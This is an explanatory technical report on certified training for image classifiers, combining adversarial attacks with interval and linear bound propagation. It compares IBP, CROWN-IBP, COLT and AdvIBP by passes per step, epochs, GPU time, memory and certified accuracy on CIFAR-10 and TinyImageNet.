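# The compute cost of certified training that combines adversarial attacks with bound propagation

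## What is certified training, and why combine attacks with bounds?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a verification program can later prove they resist small input changes. Ordinary image classifiers have many adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies even though they differ from a correctly classified input by too little for a person to notice. Certified training replaces the ordinary training loss with one that accounts for every change up to a stated size. If it works, a verifier can show, for many individual test images, that no such change alters the predicted class.

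Since 2020, the strongest methods for ReLU networks (networks built from linear layers and the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)) have included two computations in each training step that ordinary training doesn't need. One is an attack, which searches for a harmful input, and the other is a bound, which covers all the allowed inputs at once.

### The worst-case loss, from below and from above

Take an image x with correct label y. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value move by at most two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The allowed inputs therefore form a box around x. The worst-case loss is the highest loss anywhere in that box:

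$$\mathcal{L}^*(x,y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)$$

Here f(x') is the network's vector of class scores, and $\mathcal{L}$ is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Robust training looks for weights that make this maximum small on average over the data, so the problem has an outer minimisation and an inner maximisation.

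Gradient descent handles the outer minimization, but computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as deciding whether the network is robust at x, which is NP-hard (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*). A training run would have to solve this problem for every image in every epoch, so every practical method approximates the maximum, either from below or from above.

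An adversarial attack approximates the maximum loss over the box from below, since it finds one allowed input, whose loss cannot exceed the maximum. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point in the box and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Training on the inputs an attack finds is called adversarial training.

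A propagated bound approximates the maximum from above. Instead of trying particular inputs, it pushes a description of the whole box through the network and ends with limits that no allowed input can break. Writing $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ for the attack's loss and $\mathcal{L}_{ver}$ for the loss computed from the limits,

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}\le\mathcal{L}^*\le\mathcal{L}_{ver}$$

### Interval bound propagation

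The simplest such bound, and the one that matters most here, is interval bound propagation (IBP). It carries a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the rule for a linear layer in terms of each interval's centre μ = (u + l)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. If the layer computes Wz + b, then

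$$\mu_{new}=W\mu+b,\qquad r_{new}=|W|\,r$$

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new limits are μ_new − r_new and μ_new + r_new. Convolutions are linear, so the same rule covers them. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its rule is simpler still: apply ReLU to the two limits.

At the output, IBP assembles the most pessimistic set of scores, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The cross-entropy of those scores is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. (Gowal and colleagues also fold the last linear layer into the differences between class scores. Bounding a difference directly is tighter than bounding two scores separately and subtracting.)

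Each of these rules is exact for a single neuron, given the box that enters the layer. The looseness comes from treating neurons as if they could vary independently, and a network with two ReLUs is enough to show it. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let the output be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

This is |x|, so its true maximum is 1. The first layer produces x and −x, and IBP gives each an interval with centre 0 and radius 1. ReLU turns both intervals into [0, 1], and adding them gives an output interval of [0, 2]. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

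Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping track of how each neuron depends on earlier values. When a ReLU's input interval straddles zero (l < 0 < u), the ReLU is called unstable, and the bound replaces it with a straight line lying above it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

With l = −1 and u = 1 the slope is 1/2, so ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ −x/2 + 1/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x and gives an upper limit of 1 on the sum, which is exact. In a deep network, the method repeats this substitution backwards, layer by layer, until only the input remains, and only then inserts the limits of the box. CROWN is the common form of this technique.

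If the output here were the loss, a PGD attack from almost any starting point would also find the correct maximum of 1, by moving to one end of the interval. But if it started exactly at x = 0, where ReLU's slope is zero by the usual convention, the gradient would be zero, so the attack would stay there and return 0. An attack can therefore underestimate the worst-case loss when its search misses the maximum.

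### What counts as proved

A verifier checks a trained network one test image at a time. An incomplete verifier computes a bound of the kind just described and certifies the image if the bound shows that the correct class outscores every other class throughout the box. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network might be vulnerable or the bound might be loose.

A complete verifier runs until it has an answer or runs out of time. The usual design is branch and bound, which splits the problem in two, bounds each half, and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. For example, plain IBP can't prove that the two-ReLU network never exceeds 1.5, because its upper bound is 2. After a split at x = 0, ReLU(−x) is always zero on the right half, so IBP's upper bound there drops to 1. The left half is symmetric, so one split completes the proof. For image networks, the verifier generally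 splits on unstable ReLUs. With n of them there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, so the number of unstable ReLUs largely determines whether a complete verifier finishes.

The two summary measures of a trained network are clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share that a verifier proves it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Unlike accuracy under attack, which overstates true robustness, certified accuracy understates it because a proof that does not finish in time counts as a failure.

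Most comparisons use three test settings: CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour images in ten classes) at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet (64×64 images in 200 classes) at 1/255. The network is nearly always CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with a normalisation layer before each ReLU. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) calls CNN7 the de facto standard for evaluating these methods. Using the same network makes results comparable across papers but provides little evidence about other architectures.

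### Attacks alone, intervals alone

Adversarial training produces networks that are accurate and appear fairly robust when attacked. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that reimplemented and retuned the main certified training methods, also trained CNN7 with PGD alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this network reached 88.67% clean accuracy, against 91.27% for ordinary training, and kept 72.41% accuracy under a strong attack. Its certified accuracy was approximately zero, an estimate based on the first ten test images. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and failed on all ten. This is a small sample, and a network with 10% certified accuracy would fail on all ten about a third of the time, but the same thing happened with all ten adversarially trained networks in the benchmark, across three datasets.

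The attack loss evaluates the network only at single points. It doesn't directly limit how wide the intervals grow or how many ReLUs are unstable across the box, both of which a verifier has to handle.

Failed attacks don't prove that a network is robust, because they can miss images that fool it. Gowal and colleagues tested a seemingly robust network on a handwritten "eight" with a radius of 0.1, running 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. The network still classified the worst image they found as an "eight", but an exhaustive search then found an image within the same radius that it classified as a "two".

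Training on IBP bounds alone has the opposite fault. IBP is very loose on an ordinary network, but when the bound is itself the loss, gradient descent changes the weights until the bound becomes tight. Gowal and colleagues checked this by comparing the error rate that IBP could guarantee with the one from a solver that needs far more compute. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the rates were 68.44% for IBP and 67.96% for the solver, so IBP proved nearly as much as the solver did. The gap was wider at 2/255, with 55.88% for IBP and 49.98% for the solver.

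IBP training lowers clean accuracy. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, it brought CNN7 down to 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and to 26.77% on TinyImageNet, from 47.96% with ordinary training. The two-ReLU network shows why. Multiplying its output by a weight a makes the true maximum a and IBP's limit 2a. To push the limit below 1, training must reduce a to below 1/2, although any value below 1 would have been safe. The network ends up flatter than robustness requires, and a flatter function separates the classes less well. The problem gets worse with depth, since Mao and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe IBP's error as growing exponentially with the number of layers.

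### Why tighter bounds did not settle it

Several groups tried to fix this by training on tighter bounds, but got worse networks. This was unexpected because linear bounds are exact on the two-ReLU example, so training on them should not require flattening the network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why the tighter bounds gave worse results.

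They trained the same small convolutional network once with each of five bounds, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a radius of 0.3. They certified each network with the bound it was trained on. Tightness in the table below was measured separately, on one ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a higher number means a tighter bound. DeepZ uses linear bounds with the slope given above. CROWN uses the same upper line but chooses between two lower lines. hBox uses intervals only at unstable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output.

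| Bound used in training | Tightness | Loss continuous in the weights? | Sensitivity to the weights | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% |

Networks trained with IBP, the loosest bound, certify the most inputs. Yet when one bound is strictly tighter than another, the best weights for the tighter bound provably certify at least as many inputs. Since hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, there must be weights with which hBox certifies at least as many inputs as IBP does, but gradient descent does not find them.

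Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. An example is a network that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the only trainable parameter. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is always 1. CROWN chooses its lower line for an unstable ReLU by comparing −l with u, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input. It uses the constant 0 if −l ≥ u, and the ReLU's input otherwise. As w rises past zero, CROWN switches lines and the computed lower bound drops from 1 to just above 0. The gradient is zero to the left of this jump, so it doesn't indicate that the bound is about to drop. A large network has such a switching point at every unstable neuron.

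They call the other property sensitivity. The slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights through l and u. In a DeepZ network, this makes the output bound a ratio of polynomials in a small change to the first layer's weights. The degree of these polynomials can grow by a factor of up to 3M with each further pair of ReLU and linear layers, where M is the number of neurons in a layer. For IBP, the degree stays at 1 at any depth, so the loss bounds are piecewise linear in that change and much easier to optimize with gradient descent.

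The evidence that discontinuity harms training includes a nearly controlled experiment. IBP's intervals were deliberately widened before each ReLU, in one version by a constant ω and in another by a sawtooth amount between 0 and ω. The sawtooth version is always tighter, but it is discontinuous. At ω = 1, the constant version reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. The sawtooth version reached 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with the most, though results at that extreme varied a lot between random seeds. When ω was tiny, the jumps did no visible harm. The effect of sensitivity is harder to isolate because modifications that improved one property of a bound tended to worsen another, and none of the modified bounds tested beat IBP.

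These networks had three to five layers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the order was similar, with IBP at 29.0% and CROWN-IBP next at 24.3%, while CROWN ran out of memory. The rule has exceptions. CROWN-IBP slightly beat IBP on one FashionMNIST network, and training that starts with CROWN-IBP bounds and gradually shifts to IBP often does better than using IBP throughout.

Later work has only partly resolved the paradox. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that averaging the loss over small random perturbations of the weights improves training with tight bounds. A year later, Mao and colleagues still found the plain interval bound the most effective one to train on. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the resulting practice of training with IBP and using tighter bounds inside the complete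 verifiers that run afterwards. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods.

### Mixing the two

Combining attacks with bounds is attractive when a complete verifier will check the trained network. Training then doesn't have to make every image provable by IBP. It only has to keep the intervals narrow enough for the stronger verifier to complete the proof, while the attack loss helps maintain accuracy.

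Hybrid certified training uses an over-approximation coefficient between 0 and 1 to move the loss from the pure attack loss to the pure bound loss. According to De Palma and colleagues, a network trained with a coefficient near 0 is hard to verify even with complete verifiers, while one trained near 1 is easy to certify with IBP but loses clean accuracy. The weaker the verifier, the higher the best coefficient.

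A pure IBP loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low enough value on an image proves that the model is robust on that image. A mixed loss can be lower than the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove robustness, and the guarantee has to come entirely from verification after training. Each training step also has to compute both an attack and a bound.

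## What does a training step cost when only an attack or only a bound is used?

The compute cost of a training run is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{total cost}=\text{passes per step}\times\text{steps per epoch}\times\text{epochs}$$

A step processes one batch of images and updates the weights once, and an epoch is one run through the training set. A pass is one forward computation through the whole network plus the backward computation that produces gradients. The number of steps per epoch depends only on the batch size. Halving the batch size doubles the number of steps but roughly halves the work in each pass, so comparisons between methods mostly depend on the number of passes per step and the number of epochs.

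### Counting the passes

Ordinary training takes one pass per step. PGD with k steps takes about k + 1. Each attack step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which costs one forward and one backward computation, and the finished adversarial input then needs one more pass to update the weights. FGSM therefore costs two passes and seven-step PGD costs eight. (The attack steps don't need gradients for the weights, so an implementation that skips those makes each attack step a little cheaper than a full pass. The count ignores this.)

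For IBP, nearly all the arithmetic is in the linear layers. An ordinary forward computation does one matrix multiplication per layer, whereas IBP does two, Wμ for the centres and |W|r for the radii. Propagating the upper and lower limits directly would take four, because each new limit depends on both of the old ones, so Gowal and colleagues switch to centres and radii at each linear layer and back to limits at each ReLU. The backward computation also goes through both multiplications, so a training step on the bound alone takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward and backward passes.

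Their training loss also has a clean term:

$$\kappa\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{ver}$$

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 during training. The clean term needs its own pass because the centre of an interval is generally not the clean image's value. For example, if a neuron has the interval [−1, 1] and a clean value of 0, the ReLU leaves the clean value at 0 but moves the centre to 1/2. An IBP step therefore takes three passes, two more than ordinary training. Training with two-step PGD takes the same number, so bounding all allowed inputs with intervals takes less compute than a typical attack.

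Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, also put the computation for IBP at three times that of ordinary training, and tried to remove one of the three passes. Their method propagates only a radius and treats the clean value of each neuron as the centre of its interval. The result only approximates a true bound, which is acceptable in training because a verifier checks the network afterwards. However, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 25.99% with IBP to 24.51% on a small network, and from 25.68% to 21.94% on a larger one.

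### Checking the count against the clock

Gowal and colleagues timed a small MNIST network on a single GPU. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds per epoch, IBP took 3.5, and seven-step PGD took 8.5. With 1, 3 and 8 passes, all three times fit the same line:

$$\text{seconds per epoch}=0.5+1.0\times\text{passes}$$

A line has two free constants and there are three measurements, so the fit could have failed. But the measurements cover only one small network, and the times are given to the nearest half second.

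The constant half second explains why the time ratios here are lower than the pass ratios. IBP took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training rather than 3 times, and PGD took 5.7 times as long rather than 8. The constant probably comes from work done once per step regardless of the number of passes, such as loading the batch and updating the weights. If ordinary training leaves the GPU partly idle, the GPU can also do some of the extra arithmetic without taking much longer. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) timed four larger networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and IBP took between 1.9 and 3.1 times as long as ordinary training.

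Counting passes can also underestimate the difference in training time. By this count, IBP should take 1.5 times as long as the two-pass method of Boopathy and colleagues, but they measured between 1.54 and 2.24 times. This may be because they write the IBP rule in the form with four multiplications. If their code did the same, IBP would take five passes against two, a ratio of 2.5. The number of passes is therefore a good guide to which of two methods is slower, but only a rough guide to how much slower it is on a particular machine.

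A longer attack takes more time but hardly more memory, because its passes run one after another and each can discard its intermediate values before the next begins. IBP needs more memory because it has to keep the clean values, the centres and the radii of every layer until the backward computation has used them. Boopathy and colleagues calculated that this takes three times the memory of ordinary training, while Xu and colleagues measured between 1.6 and 2.6 times.

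### Linear bounds and the number of classes

Gowal and colleagues also timed an earlier method that trains on linear bounds. Even with a random-projection shortcut that reduces computation, it took two minutes per epoch on the same MNIST network, which corresponds to about 120 passes on the line above.

Backward substitution, which produces a linear bound, needs a separate row of coefficients for each quantity it bounds, and carrying one row back through the network takes about as much compute as a forward pass. CROWN needs bounds on the input of every ReLU before it can choose the lines that replace that ReLU, so it repeats the substitution for every neuron in every hidden layer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that this takes about Ln times as much compute as a forward pass, for a network with L layers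 of n neurons each.

CROWN-IBP, introduced in that paper, avoids most of this computation by taking the bounds on the inner layers from IBP. It still needs one row for each incorrect class, to bound the margin by which the correct class outscores it. With K classes, this adds K − 1 passes to IBP's three, for a total of about 12 on CIFAR-10 and about 202 on TinyImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues put the theoretical ceiling for CROWN-IBP at nine to ten times the computation of IBP on ten classes. That looks too high, since an IBP step takes three passes and 12 passes is only four times that. In their own timings, CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP. They attribute the smaller gap to CROWN-IBP's better use of the GPU and to computing the linear bound only while the perturbation radius is still rising towards its target, after which training continues with IBP alone. Boopathy and colleagues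 later described CROWN-IBP as nine times slower than IBP, which is the theoretical figure, not the measured one.

Dropping the linear bound partway through training to save compute isn't always an option. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the linear bound helped most, Zhang and colleagues kept it for the whole run. On the largest of their three main architectures, the best CROWN-IBP run had 53.97% certified accuracy, compared with 44.81% for the best IBP run, with each network certified by the bound it was trained on.

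Xu and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of classes with a technique they call loss fusion. Write m_i(x) for the margin over class i, with the margin of the correct class over itself equal to zero. The cross-entropy loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)=\log S(x),\qquad S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-m_i(x)}$$

The older procedure bounds each margin separately and puts the K results into this formula. Loss fusion treats S as the network's output and bounds it directly. Since S is a single number, the backward pass carries only one row of coefficients, regardless of the number of classes. The logarithm of an upper bound on S is an upper bound on the loss, and Xu and colleagues prove that it is never looser than the bound from separate margins when both use the same margin intervals. A training step with loss fusion takes about four passes.

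They measured time per epoch and total GPU memory for CNN7 on four GPUs, with batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for TinyImageNet:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, time | CIFAR-10, memory | TinyImageNet, time | TinyImageNet, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9 s | 4.4 GB | 56.7 s | 4.2 GB |
| IBP | 22.2 s | 7.1 GB | 112.1 s | 7.1 GB |
| CROWN-IBP, separate margins | 56.1 s | 20.5 GB | out of memory | out of memory |
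| CROWN-IBP, loss fusion | 33.4 s | 10.3 GB | 163.3 s | 10.6 GB |

Without loss fusion, CROWN-IBP is limited by memory before training time. Two of the three architectures other than CNN7 ran out of memory even on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. With loss fusion, CROWN-IBP takes about one and a half times as long as IBP on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On CNN7, it raised certified accuracy over IBP from 30.44% to 33.38% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 12.04% to 12.69% on TinyImageNet.

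### Cutting the epochs

For several years, IBP training took a lot of compute even though each step took little, because a run needed so many steps. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, and Xu and colleagues for 2,000. At three passes per step, 3,200 epochs require 9,600 passes over the training set, compared with 1,280 for 160 epochs of seven-step PGD. Boopathy and colleagues called the 3,200-epoch schedule computationally infeasible for them and trained for 350 epochs.

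The best early IBP result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also depended on more than interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's group that its guaranteed error rate of 68.44% required an additional PGD loss during training. Without that loss, the rate was 73.52%.

The long schedules were needed because IBP's bounds are extremely loose at the start of training. The usual remedy is a warm-up, which begins with ordinary training and then slowly raises the perturbation radius from zero to its target. In the schedule of Zhang and colleagues, these two phases took 1,920 of the 3,200 epochs. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* traced the need for this warm-up to two problems and made three changes to IBP training.

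One problem is the initial weights. A linear layer multiplies interval widths by |W|, and at initialization a ReLU halves them on average. If each neuron in a layer has n inputs, the expected width therefore grows by a factor of

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$$

where E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight. Under Xavier initialization, a common default, this equals √n/4, which comes to about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. A few such layers make the output limits useless. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, and the growth factor is exactly 1.

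The other problem is that IBP training tends to switch neurons off. If the upper limit on a ReLU's input is below zero, its output is always zero and its interval has no width, so gradient descent can tighten the bound by disabling neurons that the classifier needs. Shi and colleagues counter this by placing batch normalization after every convolutional and fully connected layer, whereas earlier networks had it in only some layers. It recentres the ReLU inputs around zero, so fewer ReLUs end up permanently off.

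Their third change adds two penalties during warm-up only. The first penalizes a layer whose average interval width is too far above the width at the input. The second penalizes an imbalance between neurons that are always on and those that are always off. Both penalties fade to zero as the radius reaches its target.

With these changes, 160 epochs were enough on CIFAR-10: one of ordinary training, 80 with a rising radius and 79 at the full radius. CNN7 averaged 34.42% certified accuracy at 8/255 over five runs, compared with 33.38% for Xu and colleagues' 2,000-epoch CROWN-IBP run. On TinyImageNet, 80 epochs gave 17.64%, while the best earlier result was 15.86% after 800 epochs on a larger network. Shi and colleagues certified all their networks with IBP alone.

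Much of the gain came from batch normalization. Plain IBP on the same 160-epoch schedule certified 30.57% with no batch normalization, 30.79% with it after the convolutions only, and 32.99% with it after the fully connected layer too. The new initialization did not help by itself (32.37%), while the penalties without it gave 33.66%. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion takes more compute per step than plain IBP but did worse on this schedule, at 30.33%. Shi and colleagues found that it generally needs a longer schedule.

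Nearly all of the saving in training time comes from running fewer epochs rather than from faster steps. The robust loss no longer has a clean term, but the clean images must still pass through the network because batch normalization takes its statistics from them. On one RTX 2080 Ti, an epoch of CNN7 took 30.0 seconds with ordinary training, 54.8 with IBP and 64.0 with IBP plus the penalties. The full run took 2.6 hours. Shi and colleagues estimate that the older 3,200-epoch IBP run would take 45 hours on one such GPU, which works out to about 51 seconds per epoch.

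Shi and colleagues' recipe is the low-compute baseline for hybrid methods. At three passes per step, it needs about 480 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set. A hybrid that adds an attack to every step needs more, which is justified only if it certifies more images or keeps more clean accuracy.

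## How did COLT and the other early hybrids work, and why were they expensive?

At the start of 2020, the best bound-trained network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 54.0% certified and 71.5% clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) raised these figures to 60.5% and 78.4%. Its method, convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), runs PGD attacks on the network's hidden layers as well as its input.

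A verifier can replace a network's first few layers with a region that encloses everything they can output. The proof then succeeds only if the remaining layers classify every point in that region correctly. The region usually includes points that no allowed input produces, and ordinary adversarial training never trains on them. COLT therefore attacks the hidden layers by searching the region for a point that the remaining layers misclassify, called a latent adversarial example. It then trains on that point.

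### One layer at a time

COLT's network for 2/255 has five layers and goes through four stages of training:

1. Attack the input and train all five layers.
2. Freeze the first layer, enclose its possible outputs in a convex region, attack inside that region, and train the other four layers.
3. Freeze the second layer too, enclose its outputs, attack there, and train the last three layers.
4. Freeze the third layer, and do the same for the last two.

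Let $\mathcal{L}_j$ be the loss that the attack finds inside the region after j frozen layers. In the notation of this report's earlier formulas, the training loss given by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, for stage j is

$$w\,(\mathcal{L}_j+\rho_j R_{j+1})+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{j-1}+\lambda\|\theta\|_1$$

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 over the first part of each stage, so the attack moves gradually from the previous region to the new one. The first stage has no previous region, so training moves from the clean loss to the attack loss. The last term penalizes the absolute values of the weights still being trained, because interval widths grow with |W|.

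R penalizes unstable ReLUs, those whose input interval [l, u] straddles zero, in the first layer that is still trainable. It is the sum of (−l)u over these ReLUs. The next stage freezes this layer and encloses its outputs in a region, which is tighter when fewer of the layer's ReLUs are unstable. Balunovic and Vechev set the penalty to zero in the last stage because no later stage will compute another region.

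Freezing also avoids much of the discontinuity and sensitivity that Jovanović and colleagues blamed for the poor results of training with tight bounds. The region depends only on frozen weights, so it stays a fixed set of points during gradient descent. Only the penalty R still sends a gradient through a bound, and that gradient reaches just one layer. The drawback is that a frozen layer can't adapt to anything learned in later stages.

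### Keeping the attack inside the region

PGD has to return to the allowed region after every step. For a box this only takes clipping, but for a general convex region it means solving a small optimization problem for every image at every step. COLT avoids this by using zonotopes, which are boxes that a linear map has stretched, sheared or projected:

$$h=c+Ae,\qquad -1\le e_i\le 1$$

Here h is a point in the hidden layer and c is the centre of the region. The attack changes e instead of h. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to e, takes a step, and clips each e_i to [−1, 1], so the resulting h is always inside the zonotope.

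A linear layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope exactly. At an unstable ReLU, the zonotope relaxation bounds the output between the upper line from the section on linear bounds and a parallel lower line through the origin. A new variable e_i represents the output's position between the two lines.

In the two-ReLU network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), both ReLUs have the input interval [−1, 1], so the lines have slope 1/2 and are 1/2 apart. The hidden values become

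$$h_1=\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac14+\tfrac{e_1}{4},\qquad h_2=-\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac14+\tfrac{e_2}{4}$$

and their sum is

$$h_1+h_2=\tfrac12+\tfrac{e_1+e_2}{4}$$

The input x has cancelled. The gradient with respect to e₁ and e₂ is 1/4, so the attack raises both until clipping stops them at 1, where the sum is 1. This is the true maximum. An attack inside the IBP box would move h₁ and h₂ to 1 independently and return 2, as IBP does. (TAPS, a later method, also attacks hidden layers.)

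The zonotope is still larger than the set of real hidden values. With x = 0 and e₁ = e₂ = 1, both hidden values are 1/2, although for any real input at least one of them is zero. If a later layer responded strongly to both neurons being on at once, the network could be correct on every real input and the proof could still fail. A latent attack can find this problem, but an attack on the input can't, because no real input turns both neurons on.

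The latent attack loss can be higher than the worst-case loss because the region contains too many points, or lower because the attack can miss the worst of them. A smaller latent loss therefore does not necessarily mean better certified robustness, as Fan and Li (2021) point out in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*. They see COLT's several penalty terms as a way to limit this problem.

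### Where the compute went

COLT uses eight attack steps, so once w has reached 1, a training step takes about nine passes, compared with three for an IBP step. The nine passes don't include computing the region. While w is between 0 and 1, the count roughly doubles because there are two regions to attack, except in the first stage, where the second term is a clean loss.

The zonotope adds to this because it needs one coefficient per neuron for every e_i, while IBP stores only two numbers per neuron. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with its own e_i, and every unstable ReLU adds another. For a batch of 100 images, storing the coefficients in full for the 8,192 neurons in the second layer of the 2/255 network would take about 10 GB for the input values alone.

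COLT therefore estimates the widths it needs. The radius of a neuron's interval is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, a₁, a₂ and so on. If c₁, c₂, … are independent draws from a standard Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails), then

$$\mathrm{median}\,\Big|\sum_i a_i c_i\Big|=\sum_i |a_i|$$

COLT can avoid tracking thousands of coefficients separately by passing a limited number of random combinations of them through the network and taking the median of the absolute values. This gives an estimate, so the region may not enclose every possible hidden value, which is acceptable in training.

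Tuning adds to the total compute because it requires extra training runs. The penalty weight, the learning rate and the training radius can all differ from stage to stage. Balunovic and Vechev simplified the tuning by giving each of the three a starting value and a fixed rate of change, which still leaves six numbers to tune. Their training radii ranged from 1.05 to 1.512 times the radius they wanted to certify.

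De Palma and colleagues timed the original PyTorch code on one Nvidia Titan V GPU. The 2/255 network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, took 48.3 hours to train. The 8/255 network, with one fewer convolutional layer, took 12.5 hours. Each has about 2.1 million parameters. By comparison, Shi and colleagues trained a seven-layer network with 17.2 million parameters in 2.6 hours on an RTX 2080 Ti.

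COLT's 48 hours on one GPU was not unusual for 2020, but it was a lot of compute for the size of network COLT could train. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP run took about 25 hours on four GPUs, or roughly 100 GPU-hours, for a network with eight times as many parameters. COLT's training time would also have risen quickly with depth, because a deeper network needs more stages (six for a seven-layer network) as well as more work in each pass.

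The two networks give some idea of this growth. In De Palma and colleagues' faster version of the code, the five-layer network took three times as long to train as the four-layer one. The extra stage is only part of the cause, since the larger network also has about three times as many ReLUs (49,402 against 16,634).

Verification was also slow. On COLT's code page, ETH Zurich (2020), where the method was developed, warns that certifying all 10,000 test images "can take several days" and suggests splitting them across several CPUs and GPUs. The procedure relies on Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver.

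At 8/255, COLT's published result was 51.7% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues' interval-only training later had certified accuracy about seven points higher and clean accuracy about three points lower, though on a much larger network. COLT's large advantage over bound-only training was at 2/255.

### AdvIBP: two gradients in one step

Fan and Li dropped the stages and the zonotopes. Their method, AdvIBP, computes one attack loss and one IBP loss for the whole network in every step. The attack is FGSM from a random starting point. Each step therefore takes about four passes, two for FGSM and two for the bound.

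The difficulty is how to combine the two losses, since a change in the weights that lowers one can raise the other. AdvIBP looks at the two gradients, g_adv and g_IBP. If their dot product is positive, the update follows the line that bisects the angle between them, which lowers both losses. Otherwise AdvIBP gives one loss priority and removes from its gradient the part that conflicts with the other. When the attack loss has priority, the update is

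$$g_{adv}-\frac{g_{adv}\cdot g_{IBP}}{\|g_{IBP}\|^2}\,g_{IBP}$$

For example, if g_adv = (1, 0) and g_IBP = (−1, 1), the update subtracts a small multiple of (1/2, 1/2). This vector is perpendicular to g_IBP, so the update lowers the attack loss and leaves the IBP loss unchanged to first order. Using the sum of the gradients, (0, 1), instead would not lower the attack loss to first order.

When the attack loss and the IBP loss conflict, AdvIBP chooses which gets priority based on how thorough the attack was. It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the box if it kept its current slope. If this estimate is below a threshold, the attack is close to a local maximum and the attack loss gets priority. The threshold falls to zero during training, so the attack loss usually gets priority early on and the IBP loss later. AdvIBP computes the weights on the two losses from running averages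 of past gradients, not from the current batch, to avoid biasing the update.

This balancing raised the largest network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 33.43%, from 26.22% with the same warm-up and a fixed, equal weight on each loss. CROWN-IBP was only slightly behind on the same architecture, at 33.06%. In a separate comparison, AdvIBP had higher certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP on all seven architectures, with a median of 30.64% against 28.68%.

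AdvIBP did much worse at 2/255. Its largest network had 59.39% clean and 48.34% certified accuracy, about 19 and 12 points below COLT. Its certified accuracy was also nearly six points below that of CROWN-IBP, which used a tighter verifier. Fan and Li suspect that minimizing the IBP loss at such a small radius uses up too much of the network's capacity to learn. Their explanation fits the training method, which by the end favors the IBP loss in most conflicts with the adversarial loss. Certification also uses IBP, so the network has to be provable with interval bounds alone.

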